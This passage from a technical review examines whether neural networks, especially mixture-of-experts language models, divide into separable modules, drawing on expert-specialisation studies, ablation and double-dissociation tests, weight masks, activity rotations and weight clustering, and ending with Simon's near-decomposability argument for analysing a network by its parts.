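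The dictionaries had 32,768 features for OLMoE and 131,072 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, the researchers took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, and grouped descriptions of the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. They argue that if an expert covered one coherent domain, its features should all fall into one cluster. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 clusters for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 16.6 expected from random assignment. One expert responded to both medical conditions and electronic components.

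Requiring each expert to cover only one cluster is too strict, however. An expert for all of computing could cover several of the 50 clusters, and a layer of gpt-oss-20b has only 32 experts, so some would have to cover more than one even if no two experts shared a cluster. The result is stronger evidence against very narrow experts than against broad ones. It also shows some coherence, since the features were less scattered than expected by chance.

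Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why one expert might handle unrelated jobs. Topics that rarely occur in the same text can share an expert without interfering with each other, and load balancing over a few documents pushes the model to spread text on a single topic across many experts.

They also retested the labelling method from *The Expert Strikes Back*. On OLMoE, its descriptions scored 0.305, compared with 0.602 for descriptions based on each expert's 45 most useful features. The method originally scored over 0.8, but that test used passages where the expert had its largest effect, half of the test passages were positive, and the judging was more lenient. Always answering "yes" would score 0.67 on the original test and 0.26 on the new one, where 15% of the passages were positive. Herbst and colleagues' labels seem to describe what an expert does when its effect is largest, and to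 leave out much of what it does the rest of the time.

Even the better descriptions, at 0.602, leave a good deal of the routing unexplained.

### Subfields within domains

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, used the same kind of tool on a different part of the layer. They trained sparse autoencoders with about a million features on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. That output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so the strength of an active feature divides exactly among them:

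*f* = Σ *g*ⱼ (*w* · *u*ⱼ) + *b*

where *u*ⱼ is the output of expert *j*, *w* is the row of encoder weights for the feature, and *b* is a constant. If one expert adds 3 to a feature and another adds 1, their shares are 75% and 25%. (The researchers left out negative contributions.)

The experts' shares of each feature were much more uneven than the router's weights. In layer 30, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of it on average, while the largest router weight averaged 23%. Zhuo and colleagues count an expert as dominating a feature if its average share, rescaled so that all the experts' shares add up to 1, is at least 20%. By this standard, 85% of the features in layer 30 had one or two dominant experts. Most pairs of experts dominated almost no features in common.

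GPT-5.5 labelled each expert from descriptions of the features it dominated, then sorted the 128 labels for layer 30 into 11 domains. Computing had 28 experts, text form (such as punctuation and document structure) had 21, and mathematics and reasoning had 20. Experts in the same domain had separate subfields. The table shows how many of an expert's features matched its theme, and how many of the other 127 experts' features matched that same theme.

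| Theme | This expert | Other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These figures are impressive, but they cover only four experts with recognisable themes, and some others were less coherent. Expert 72 got the label "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", the sort of combination that Lasy and colleagues describe.

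The method also counts every feature once, however rarely it is active. An expert could dominate thousands of rare features about Java and still be used mostly for a few very common ones. Zhuo and colleagues found no expert whose features overlapped with those of many others, but such a count might miss a generalist that mainly handled common words.

### The Standing Committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for generalist experts, which are used across many domains. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and recorded the weights that the router gave to experts in three models. In each layer they identified a "Standing Committee" of experts that were among the *k* highest-weighted in more than 80% of the domains and had the best combinations of high rank and little variation in rank between domains.

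The committees had one to five members. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the router's weight, even though the model also has shared experts meant to handle general work. On average, the sets of top experts for two domains had an overlap of about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A major limitation of these figures is that, by default, the researchers recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end the same way whatever the subject, so the same experts would probably handle that token even if different experts had handled the earlier tokens about chemistry or law.

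A repeat of the DeepSeek-V2-Lite analysis on web text in ten languages tested whether the pattern depended on exam questions. Small committees appeared again, but mostly with different members. In the 14 layers with published results for both, only 8 of the 28 committee members for web text had also been members for the exam. That is more overlap than chance would produce, but a committee that changes this much with the kind of text is hardly independent of the input, even if it is stable across exam subjects.

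Wang, Xu and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to more than a third. They acknowledge that they didn't compare this with removing other experts. In the worst case, the model answered 62% of the questions and got about one in twenty of those right, while guessing among the four options would get one in four. A loss of knowledge or reasoning can't explain a score worse than guessing, so the removal probably also disrupted the form of the answers.

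In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) got a different result with a larger model, Command A+, which has 128 experts per layer. When they switched off up to 32 of the most widely shared experts, accuracy on a harder version of the exam fell by only about 11 percentage points, with no sudden collapse. The two experiments used different models and chose the experts differently, but the second suggests that a heavily used expert is not necessarily indispensable.

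### Neurons within and across experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggest that the whole expert may be the wrong unit of analysis. To score each neuron, they multiplied its activation by the router's weight for its expert and by the size of its outgoing weights, then summed the squares of these products over a set of texts. They did this for nine categories of text in six models and kept the top-scoring 6.25% of neurons for each category.

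Two separate samples from the same category shared 58–74% of these neurons, while samples from different categories shared 15–24%. Random choice would give about 6%. So different subjects use different neurons, although some neurons matter for several subjects.

The selected neurons also clustered in particular experts. Between 13% and 23% of experts held unusually many of the neurons that mattered for only one given category, and together contained 66–83% of those neurons. The router sent these experts a larger share of tokens from that category than from others, but they also served other categories. An expert can therefore be partly specialised for code or medicine while much of its capacity is used for something else, which would explain why some researchers find domain experts and others don't.

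Task format also affected which neurons were selected. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with longer written answers in the same subject area, only 35% of the selected neurons matched on average, versus 61–67% for two samples in the same format. This is another reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from exam questions alone.

They also tracked the importance of experts and neurons through OLMoE's training. Between neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the ranking of experts hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99. The ranking of neurons changed more, with a correlation of 0.94 between neighbouring checkpoints and only 0.34 between the first and last. Neurons kept changing in importance even when the routing barely changed, so an expert's contents may not be stable even if the pattern of which experts run is.

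### Which disagreements are real

Much of the conflict comes from what each team counted.

| Study | Models | Unit | Which activity counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | 12 for neurons, 3 for labels | Neurons and whole experts | For labels, the passages where an expert has most effect |
| Lasy and colleagues | OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b | Features that predict routing | Any text the router sends to the expert |
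| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Features in the layer's output | Every feature equally, common or rare |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Router weights | Mainly the last token of exam questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Six models | Neurons | Total contribution over a set of documents |

The generalists and the subfield specialists may be the same experts. Both teams studied Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer 30 committee is experts 40, 65 and 116, and Zhuo and colleagues list expert 40 in that layer as a specialist in competitive programming. If one team numbered the layers from zero and the other from one, the matching committee is experts 24, 57 and 92, and they list expert 57 as the specialist in front-end web development. Under either numbering, at least one committee member has a narrow label. An expert that handles the end of every exam question and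 also thousands of features about web pages would look like a generalist in one study and a specialist in the other.

Specialising in narrow operations is also partly compatible with specialising in broad domains, because some operations, such as closing a LaTeX bracket, occur mostly in one domain. Experts' roles vary with the depth of the layer as well. In Herbst and colleagues' examples, early experts join pieces of words together, middle experts handle grammar and subject knowledge, and late experts enforce formatting, so a study of one layer can't settle what experts do in general.

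The disagreement between Lasy and colleagues and Zhuo and colleagues seems more substantial. If 87% of an expert's features concern Java, it is hard to describe that expert as a collection of unrelated specialities. The disagreement may be partly due to the models, since a layer has 32 experts in gpt-oss-20b, 64 in OLMoE and 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and each expert has to cover more when there are fewer of them. It may also arise partly because what makes the router choose an expert can differ from what the expert then contributes. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same layer of the same model, which would be the obvious way to test these explanations.

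The oldest and simplest account, that each expert specialises in a broad domain, has the weakest support. Salomone and colleagues tested groups of 16 experts in Command A+ that the router favoured for mathematics, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. The Arabic group was the only one whose removal reliably harmed performance in its own area much more than in the others.

### Experts trained on separate data

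All these studies examined experts that were trained together and had no assigned roles. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose experts were trained separately, so that organisations could contribute to it without sharing their data.

Each data owner starts with the same ordinary model, trained on public text. The owner copies its feed-forward layers to make a new expert and trains the copy on private data. The original feed-forward layers run alongside it as a second expert, and both they and the attention layers stay frozen. The owner also trains the row of the router's weight table that produces the new expert's score. Joining the experts then only requires putting their rows together in one table.

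Each expert is trained alongside the frozen original, which is meant to make it work with the original and so, indirectly, with experts it was not trained with. The table shows results for a model with four experts: the public one and one each for mathematics, code and educational text.

| System | Average score | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Public model, further trained on mathematics | 42.5 | 50.4 |
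| Four experts, trained without the frozen partner | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| Four experts, trained with it | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| The same, with the router tuned on public data | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Without the shared frozen partner, the combined model lost most of its mathematical ability, even though it still included a mathematics expert. Training modules separately isn't enough to make them combine well, and in this case most of the improvement came from the shared partner.

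Shi and colleagues then added four more experts, for news, creative writing, academic papers and Reddit posts. Without router tuning, mathematics and coding scores stayed about the same, but the average on five general question-answering tests fell from 58.6 to 53.2. With tuning, that average was 59.8 both before and after the experts were added. The later tests used more questions, so small differences mean little. An added expert can therefore affect tasks it wasn't meant for, by competing for tokens that other experts used to handle.

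Removing the news expert lowered the quality of generated news and left other tasks largely unaffected. Removing it also guarantees to the data's owner that no parameter that learned from the news data remains. If nobody has tuned the router since the experts were joined, the remaining network is identical to one built without the news expert.

But as with the layers in Gesmundo and Dean's system, an expert's training data doesn't show which operations it performs. The router often used the public expert alongside the specialised one, and it combined experts differently from layer to layer. The separate models, each trained on a single private data set, also mostly did poorly outside their own subject. The one trained on code averaged 27.5 on the tests in the table, well below the average for the public model it started from.

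### Pools of experts for each document

EMO encourages experts to form groups without labelled data. During training, the router averages its probabilities over a whole document to select a pool of experts, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents so the model learns to work with groups of different sizes. Load balancing covers many documents at once, so different documents can use different experts without each document being split up.

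Wang, Bhagia and Min trained EMO and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Both have 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert, and run eight for each token. With all experts available, EMO scored 0.4 points higher than the standard model on MMLU and 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four other sets of tests.

They then kept only the experts that the router used most for a given subject, such as physics or history, and deleted the rest.

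| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

A few example questions were enough to choose the experts. A more elaborate selection method helped the standard model when it kept many experts, but didn't prevent its large losses when it kept few. The difference evidently came from training rather than from a better way of finding experts that were already specialised.

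The experts in the two models also specialise in different things. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that handled them, the standard model's groups were categories such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's were topics such as health or US politics. Since the architecture and data were the same, whether experts divide text by grammar or by subject can depend on a constraint in the training method, and may differ from one mixture-of-experts model to another.

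The units that can work alone in EMO are still large groups of up to 32 experts per layer, and a group's behaviour depends partly on the rest of the model. In a preliminary test, the researchers trained one 32-expert group further on its own and then put it back into the full model. The full model improved but did not do as well as the retrained group alone.

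## Separability and tests by removal

Two functions of a network are separable if each can be disrupted without disrupting the other. This definition is causal because it concerns what the network can still do when a part is missing, whereas usage tables and probes record when a part is active or what its activations contain.

### Ablation and double dissociation

The usual test is ablation, which means switching a part off, normally by setting its weights or outputs to zero, and measuring the damage. Suppose that removing part A lowers a network's accuracy at addition from 95% to 40% but barely affects multiplication. Part A may do the addition, or addition may be the more fragile skill, so that any damage of this size would have had the same effect. If removing part B harms multiplication but spares addition, the two results form a double dissociation, and fragility can't explain both.

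The method comes from the study of brain injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) defines a double dissociation index. The index is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative.

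One of their tests used small recurrent networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a signal for which of the two to report. The table shows average accuracy after removing parts of the networks' activity (how they found these parts is explained later).

| Part removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion part | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour part | 84.6% | 55.8% |
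| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. The scale goes up to 1, but guessing gives 50% on this task, so complete loss of one skill would lower accuracy by only 37 points. The index is about three quarters of the highest value achievable on this task.

### Responding to a task without being needed for it

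A part can respond selectively to a task and still be unnecessary for it. In the same networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction of activity that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each accounted for about 77% of the variation in the evidence it predicted. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Similarly, a car's speedometer tracks the car's speed closely, but the car goes just as fast without it. In the network, the information was probably also present in other directions, because removing a larger group of directions did destroy the skill. A part that predicts a task well is a reasonable candidate for removal, but only removing it can show whether the network depends on it.

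### Shared parts and spare parts

Many networks have early layers that every task needs. If a first layer detects edges for both reading digits and recognising faces, removing it ruins both skills. The skills can still be separable, because the definition requires only that each skill also has a part whose removal harms that skill alone. The early layer then belongs to both functions. In the last row of the table, for example, removing everything outside the motion and colour parts lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points.

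Redundant parts are harder to test by removal. If a network contains two copies of a circuit and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so testing the parts one at a time would suggest that both are useless. Their function becomes visible only when both are removed. A layer of 128 experts has 8,128 pairs to test, and there may be a third copy, which testing pairs would miss. So when an ablation has no effect, it shows only that the network can do without that part while the rest is intact.

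*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes large language models as highly redundant overall, but liable to lose specific functions completely when certain critical circuits are damaged.

### Double dissociations without modules

A double dissociation doesn't prove that a network has two modules. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to map written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly harmed concrete words. But the network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, so neither set was a module for one kind.

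Double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism that still shows apparent double dissociations, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random many times, a few of the injuries will harm one task much more than the other. Choosing in advance which parts to damage and repeating the test on several networks guards against this.

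Language models raise the same difficulty as Plaut's network. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) used a test based on human language disorders to classify the faults caused by damaging different components. Damage to feed-forward layers led to vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, while damage to attention produced different symptoms. The two components evidently contribute different things, but every token passes through both, so the result doesn't show that either has a function of its own.

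### Learning masks over frozen weights

In all these tests, someone has to choose the part to remove. Csordás and colleagues used training to find it. They trained a network normally, froze its weights, and chose a target function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply. They then trained again to identify the weights that function needs.

Each weight *w*ᵢ gets an adjustable score *l*ᵢ, and the network keeps the weight with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*l*ᵢ)). This probability starts at 0.9. In each round of training, the method randomly keeps or deletes every weight according to its probability, runs the network on addition problems only, and adjusts the scores to reduce

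*L* + *α* Σ *l*ᵢ

where *L* is the error on addition. The second term pushes every score down, so a weight survives only if addition needs it. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above one half.

As with hard routing, the on-off choice has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. The final mask is still strictly on or off, because rescaling the weights could retrain the network to do something new.

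If the strength *α* is too low, the mask keeps weights that addition doesn't need, and if *α* is too high, the mask deletes some that addition does need. Csordás and colleagues set *α* by training a mask on the whole task and raising *α* until accuracy began to fall, then lowering it slightly. In a test with image classifiers, two masks trained separately for the same function overlapped by 93% on average.

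A mask allows two experiments. Keeping only the weights it selects tests whether they are enough to perform the function. Inverting the mask, which deletes those weights and keeps the rest, tests whether the function depends on them and whether other functions still work without them.

### Different functions and repeated functions

Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties they expected of a modular solution. A network should use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when it repeats a function.

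To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, keeping the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which to perform. To test the second, they trained networks to calculate *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum, though one adder could do both. They used ordinary feed-forward networks and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

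Keeping only the weights for one function always left accuracy at 100% on that function and 3% or less on the other. The inverted masks gave different results. Each cell below gives accuracy on the first function, then on the second.

| Functions | Network | First function's weights deleted | Second function's weights deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, multiplication | Feed-forward | 13%, 69% | 20%, 17% |
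| Addition, multiplication | LSTM | 2%, 6% | 1%, 2% |
| *a* + *b*, *c* + *d* | Feed-forward | 20%, 94% | 92%, 21% |
| *a* + *b*, *c* + *d* | LSTM | 2%, 100% | 99%, 2% |

Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to have the first property but not the second. Their evidence for the first is that addition and multiplication used partly different weights, mostly in the hidden layers. But the two operations were not separable by the stricter standard, because deleting multiplication's weights also destroyed addition. This probably happened because the two shared many weights in the input and output layers and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights overall.

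The clean double dissociation appears where the two functions are identical. The network had learned addition twice, in two separate places. A double dissociation can therefore show that two tasks use different parts of a network without showing that those parts do different things. Here the separation depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on what the network did with them.

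Csordás and colleagues checked that their method could detect sharing. They copied the input and output weights for one sum to the other, so that both sums entered and left the hidden layers in the same format, and the masks then overlapped almost completely. They suspect that networks rarely learn this arrangement because sharing an adder requires both pairs of numbers to reach it in the same format. An ordinary layer uses the same weights to move information and to transform it, which makes a common format hard to learn.

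When Csordás and colleagues deleted the hidden weights for one sum but left the input and output layers intact, accuracy was still around 90% on both sums. The hidden layers apparently contained other sub-networks that could compute the same sum. The paper doesn't explain this result, but it means that a mask may find just one of several sets of weights that are each sufficient for the task.

### Repeated learning in larger tasks

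The same lack of reuse appeared in less artificial tasks. In one experiment, a network learned to read handwritten digits under 11 different scramblings of the pixels, one after another. Only the first layer has to change to undo a scrambling, but each new task reused less than 20% of the weights in later layers as long as unused weights were available.

Another experiment used SCAN, a data set of commands like "jump twice" that a network translates into actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all kinds of command, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared in combinations. If the network had one rule for "twice", the weights the mask kept should still have handled "jump twice". Accuracy on commands like this fell sharply, and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the "jump" action. The network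 evidently had weights for particular combinations, even though it had learned from examples of all of them. Accuracy also fell when they trained masks on easy school mathematics problems and tested the masked networks on harder ones of the same type.

To find the weights that serve a single class of image, one experiment trained a weight mask on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR10 and tested the masked network on all ten. Accuracy on the missing class dropped by 40–60% in a small network and by nearly 100% in a network with 110 layers, while accuracy on the other classes hardly dropped. With the weights for aeroplanes removed, the network classified aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often have a similar blue background.

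### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules among individual weights. Saha and colleagues instead looked among patterns of activity, because two functions can use all the same neurons and still be separable. They collect the activity of a network's neurons in a list *h* and look for a matrix *Q* that converts it into a new list,

*z* = *Qh*

which splits into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual block for everything else. They define three levels of modularity by how much freedom *Q* has. In the examples below, *a* and *b* are signals belonging to functions A and B.

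| Level | What *Q* can do | Two neurons it could separate |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Reorder the neurons | *a* and *b* |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the axes | *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* |
| Linear | Also stretch and shear them, within limits | *a* + *b* and *b* |

In the second example, removing either neuron damages both signals. But adding their activities gives 2*a* and subtracting them gives 2*b*, and these combinations are at right angles, so a rotation can separate the signals. In the third example, subtracting the second neuron's activity from the first's gives *a*, and the second neuron already gives *b*. These combinations are not at right angles, so separating the signals takes a more general linear map. Each level of separability includes the one before it.

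For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train *Q* along with two simple readouts. One is trained to produce the answers to task A from the first block alone, and the other to produce the answers to task B from the second. They then run the original network on new trials. At every time step, they convert its activity to *z*, set one block to zero, convert the result back and let the network continue.

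The networks had 256 neurons each and learned 11 tasks taken from earlier neuroscience research. The main comparison was between two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus function, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and keeps growing for positive ones. Others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1.

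| Network | Specialised neurons | Index for neurons | Index after rotation | Index after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 74% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 30% | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

At the level of neurons, the tanh network has no modules for these tasks. Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. After a rotation, either task could be disrupted while the other was largely spared, and a general linear map improved the separation further. The softplus network was already separable at the level of neurons.

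The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 shows that the search is imperfect. A rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse than the best rotation. In the motion and colour task, neurons and rotations both scored close to zero, and only general linear maps worked.

### Content, style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues also applied the method to existing vision and language models. For vision, they trained *Q* on photographs redrawn in the styles of many paintings, so that images with the same content would be similar in the first block and images with the same style would be similar in the second. They tested it on 100 scenes, each in 100 styles, by finding every image's nearest neighbours within each block.

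In Swin-Base, a transformer for images, neighbours in the style block were 16.1 times as likely to share the image's style as neighbours in the content block, and the equivalent ratio for content was 5.3. With rotations, the ratios were 7.2 for style and 2.6 for content. With a reordering of neurons, both were close to 1, meaning no separation. Most other vision models showed the same pattern, but style separated poorly in the ResNet family.

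For language, one block was for grammar and the other for meaning. In three models with between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the grammar block mainly retrieved sentences with the same structure and the meaning block mainly retrieved paraphrases.

None of these vision and language tests removed anything from a working model. They show that content and style, or grammar and meaning, occupy different directions in the activity, but not that the model depends on those directions separately. This difference matters because in Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, the directions that predicted best turned out to be unnecessary. Saha and colleagues accept that behavioural tests are the natural next step, such as checking whether removing the content block harms object recognition but spares judgements of texture.

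### Whether the method finds modules or makes them

A flexible map trained to separate two tasks might produce a separation where the network has none. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check for this. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps that stretched the activity just as much scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base also removed almost all the separation.

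The method also failed, as it should, on pairs of tasks that overlap. In one pair, the first task was to report the stronger of two stimuli, and the second added a delay between the stimuli, so it required everything the first did. Even with the most favourable settings, the index for this pair was 0.052 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. It was no higher for a pair that overlapped only partially.

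These controls are good evidence that the method depends on something already in the network, but they don't show that the method's boundaries are the only possible ones. Researchers choose the two functions and the size of each block, and during training Saha and colleagues kept whichever version of *Q* did best on a quick estimate of the dissociation. Some of the maps for images stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others. It is also still unknown whether a network would split as cleanly into five or ten functions.

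The blocks have no parameters of their own, so they are not modules in the structural sense either. The same weights can drive activity in both blocks. A researcher can switch a block off but can't take it out and run it alone.

### Clusters in the weights

Another approach looks for modules in the wiring of an ordinary network, without considering what the network does. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat each neuron as a point and each weight as a link whose strength is the weight's size, ignoring its sign. An algorithm then divides the neurons into 12 clusters with strong links inside and weak links between them. The score is

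n-cut = Σ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

where *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links from cluster *X*ᵢ to all the others, and vol(*X*ᵢ) adds up the strengths of all the links of each neuron in the cluster. A network with evenly spread connections scores about 11, and a lower score means clearer clusters.

A few large weights can create clusters by accident, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer and compared each network's score with those of its shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers trained by other people were more clustered than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks varied. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons, usually made simple networks more clustered than their shuffled copies, but medium-sized image classifiers generally also needed their weak weights deleted.

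One hypothesis is that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, researchers put two digits side by side in one image. Some networks had to add the digits, while others received two copies of the same digit and had to name it. The adding networks were more clustered than the naming networks when each was compared with its own shuffled copies, but not in absolute terms. This hints at a link between wiring and function, although a score based only on weights can't show whether the clusters match the two halves of the image.

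Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, directly tested what clusters do by removing them and comparing the damage with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unusually many clusters were important, but the average cluster often was not. Average importance ranged from 0.68 to 1.21 depending on the network and the clustering method, where 1 means as important as a random group.

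Removing a cluster of neurons rarely harmed some classes of image much more than others, and in many cases the damage was more even than when random groups were removed. In most networks, however, a single artificial image could activate a whole cluster unusually strongly, which suggests that its neurons respond to related features. Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying, since it doesn't identify what a group does.

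Csordás and colleagues did find weights that served single classes, but in different networks. Both results can be true if those weights run through several clusters. Csordás and colleagues had argued against grouping whole neurons, because two functions can use the same neuron through different weights.

### Sparse training

Training can also encourage functional modules that nobody designed. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained ordinary networks to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) simultaneously, with a penalty on weight size that drives many weights to zero. They then switched off each weight in turn and measured the change in each of the five outputs. For each output, they kept only the most influential quarter of each layer's weights, excluding any whose effect was close to zero.

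With a strong enough penalty, these small sub-networks were nearly as accurate as the full network on their own rule, but less accurate on the other rules. The sub-networks specialised mostly in the deepest layer, while weights in the first layer tended to serve several rules. A standard penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing them, produced larger and less specialised sub-networks.

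This test keeps a part and deletes the rest, so it shows that the part is sufficient. The addition and multiplication masks of Csordás and colleagues also passed such a test, but failed when the researchers inverted them. The difference between rules could also be small. In networks that gave extra weight to one of two particular rules, the sub-networks' accuracy relative to the full network was only 16 to 19 points higher on their own rule than on the others. However, accuracy here is the share of correct binary digits, so a sub-network that had lost a rule completely would still get many digits right.

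Shi, Ouyang and Qian also combined sub-networks without retraining, feeding *a* and the output of the addition sub-network into the multiplication sub-network to get *a*(*a* + *b*). At the two strongest penalties they report for this test, the combination matched or beat the full network. This shows that the extracted parts still work, but it is weaker evidence about how the network is organised inside, because the parts exchanged numbers in the network's ordinary input and output format. The full network could be run twice in the same way.

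### Functions that cross the drawn lines

Functional modules can therefore exist in networks designed without any, and they need not match the modules that a designer builds in. Csordás and colleagues explain how a mismatch can arise when hand-built blocks pass a single list of numbers to one another. If that list stores several variables, a block has to pick out the right ones as well as perform its operation. Adding the first two variables then requires different weights from adding the last two, so the network may need two adders, in one block or in two. In mixture-of-experts models, too, some of the neurons that matter for one category of text lie outside the experts that specialise in it.

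This limits what a failed removal test can show. A researcher who tested only the neurons carrying *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* would conclude that the two functions are inseparable. The same can happen with experts or any other module drawn in a diagram. When removing each module slightly harms every function, the functions may be entangled, or they may be separable by a division that the diagram doesn't show.

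## The argument from modular design to analysis by parts

The hope of understanding a modular network one module at a time rests on an argument that people rarely write out. It has four premises:

1. Each module does one thing that a person can describe.
2. It does the same thing wherever the network uses it.
3. Only what the analyst reads passes through the interface.
4. The behaviour of the whole follows from the parts and the rule that joins them.

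If all four are true, an analyst can explain the system by studying the modules separately and putting the findings together. A short program made of well-tested functions comes close to this. Some definitions of modularity already include this conclusion. *Modularity*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, defines modularity as the extent to which a system divides into interacting modules "that can be understood separately". By that definition, a diagram can't show that a network is modular, because someone has to try to understand the parts separately.

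### Near-decomposability

The best general reason to expect the argument to work comes from Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example is a building with good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 30 degrees, and another has cubicles at 20 and 40. After several hours the first room is at about 20 degrees throughout and the second at about 30, almost as if each were isolated. After several days both are at 25.

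Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only through an aggregate, here a room's average temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Simon thought this structure was a large part of why people can understand complex systems, and suspected that important systems without it might largely escape our understanding.

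Writers on AI safety have similar hopes for neural networks. *Modularity*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, presents the view that a more modular system is more likely to be understandable in terms of high-level abstractions. Ruthenis (2022), in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, argues that two modules that work together will develop a consistent format for the information they exchange, so anyone who learns the format can read every message. Wong (2025), in *Modularity and assembly*, draws on Charles Perrow's work, which attributes accidents partly to components that interact in too many ways for operators to follow.

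But not all of Simon's reasons apply to trained networks. He explained why nearly decomposable systems are common with a story about two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. One uses stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. With a 1% chance of interruption per part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. End-to-end training doesn't require any part to be stable on its own, so it lacks this pressure towards modularity.

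Weak links are also safer to ignore in a building than in a network. Heat flows in proportion to the difference in temperature, so little passes through a well-insulated wall. In a network, a small signal can push a neuron past its threshold or change which expert a router selects, and so change the whole answer. Béna and Goodman's two modules became entangled even when they had few connections. In a feed-forward network, each module uses the previous one's output immediately, so there is no short period in which each module settles before the others affect it.

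### One job in every setting

The premise that each module does one describable thing is often false in networks trained end to end. Subramanian and colleagues found modules doing one another's work. In the tests for parse trees, few capsules could represent single parts. The 2026 studies of experts reached conflicting conclusions about whether an expert has one job or several.

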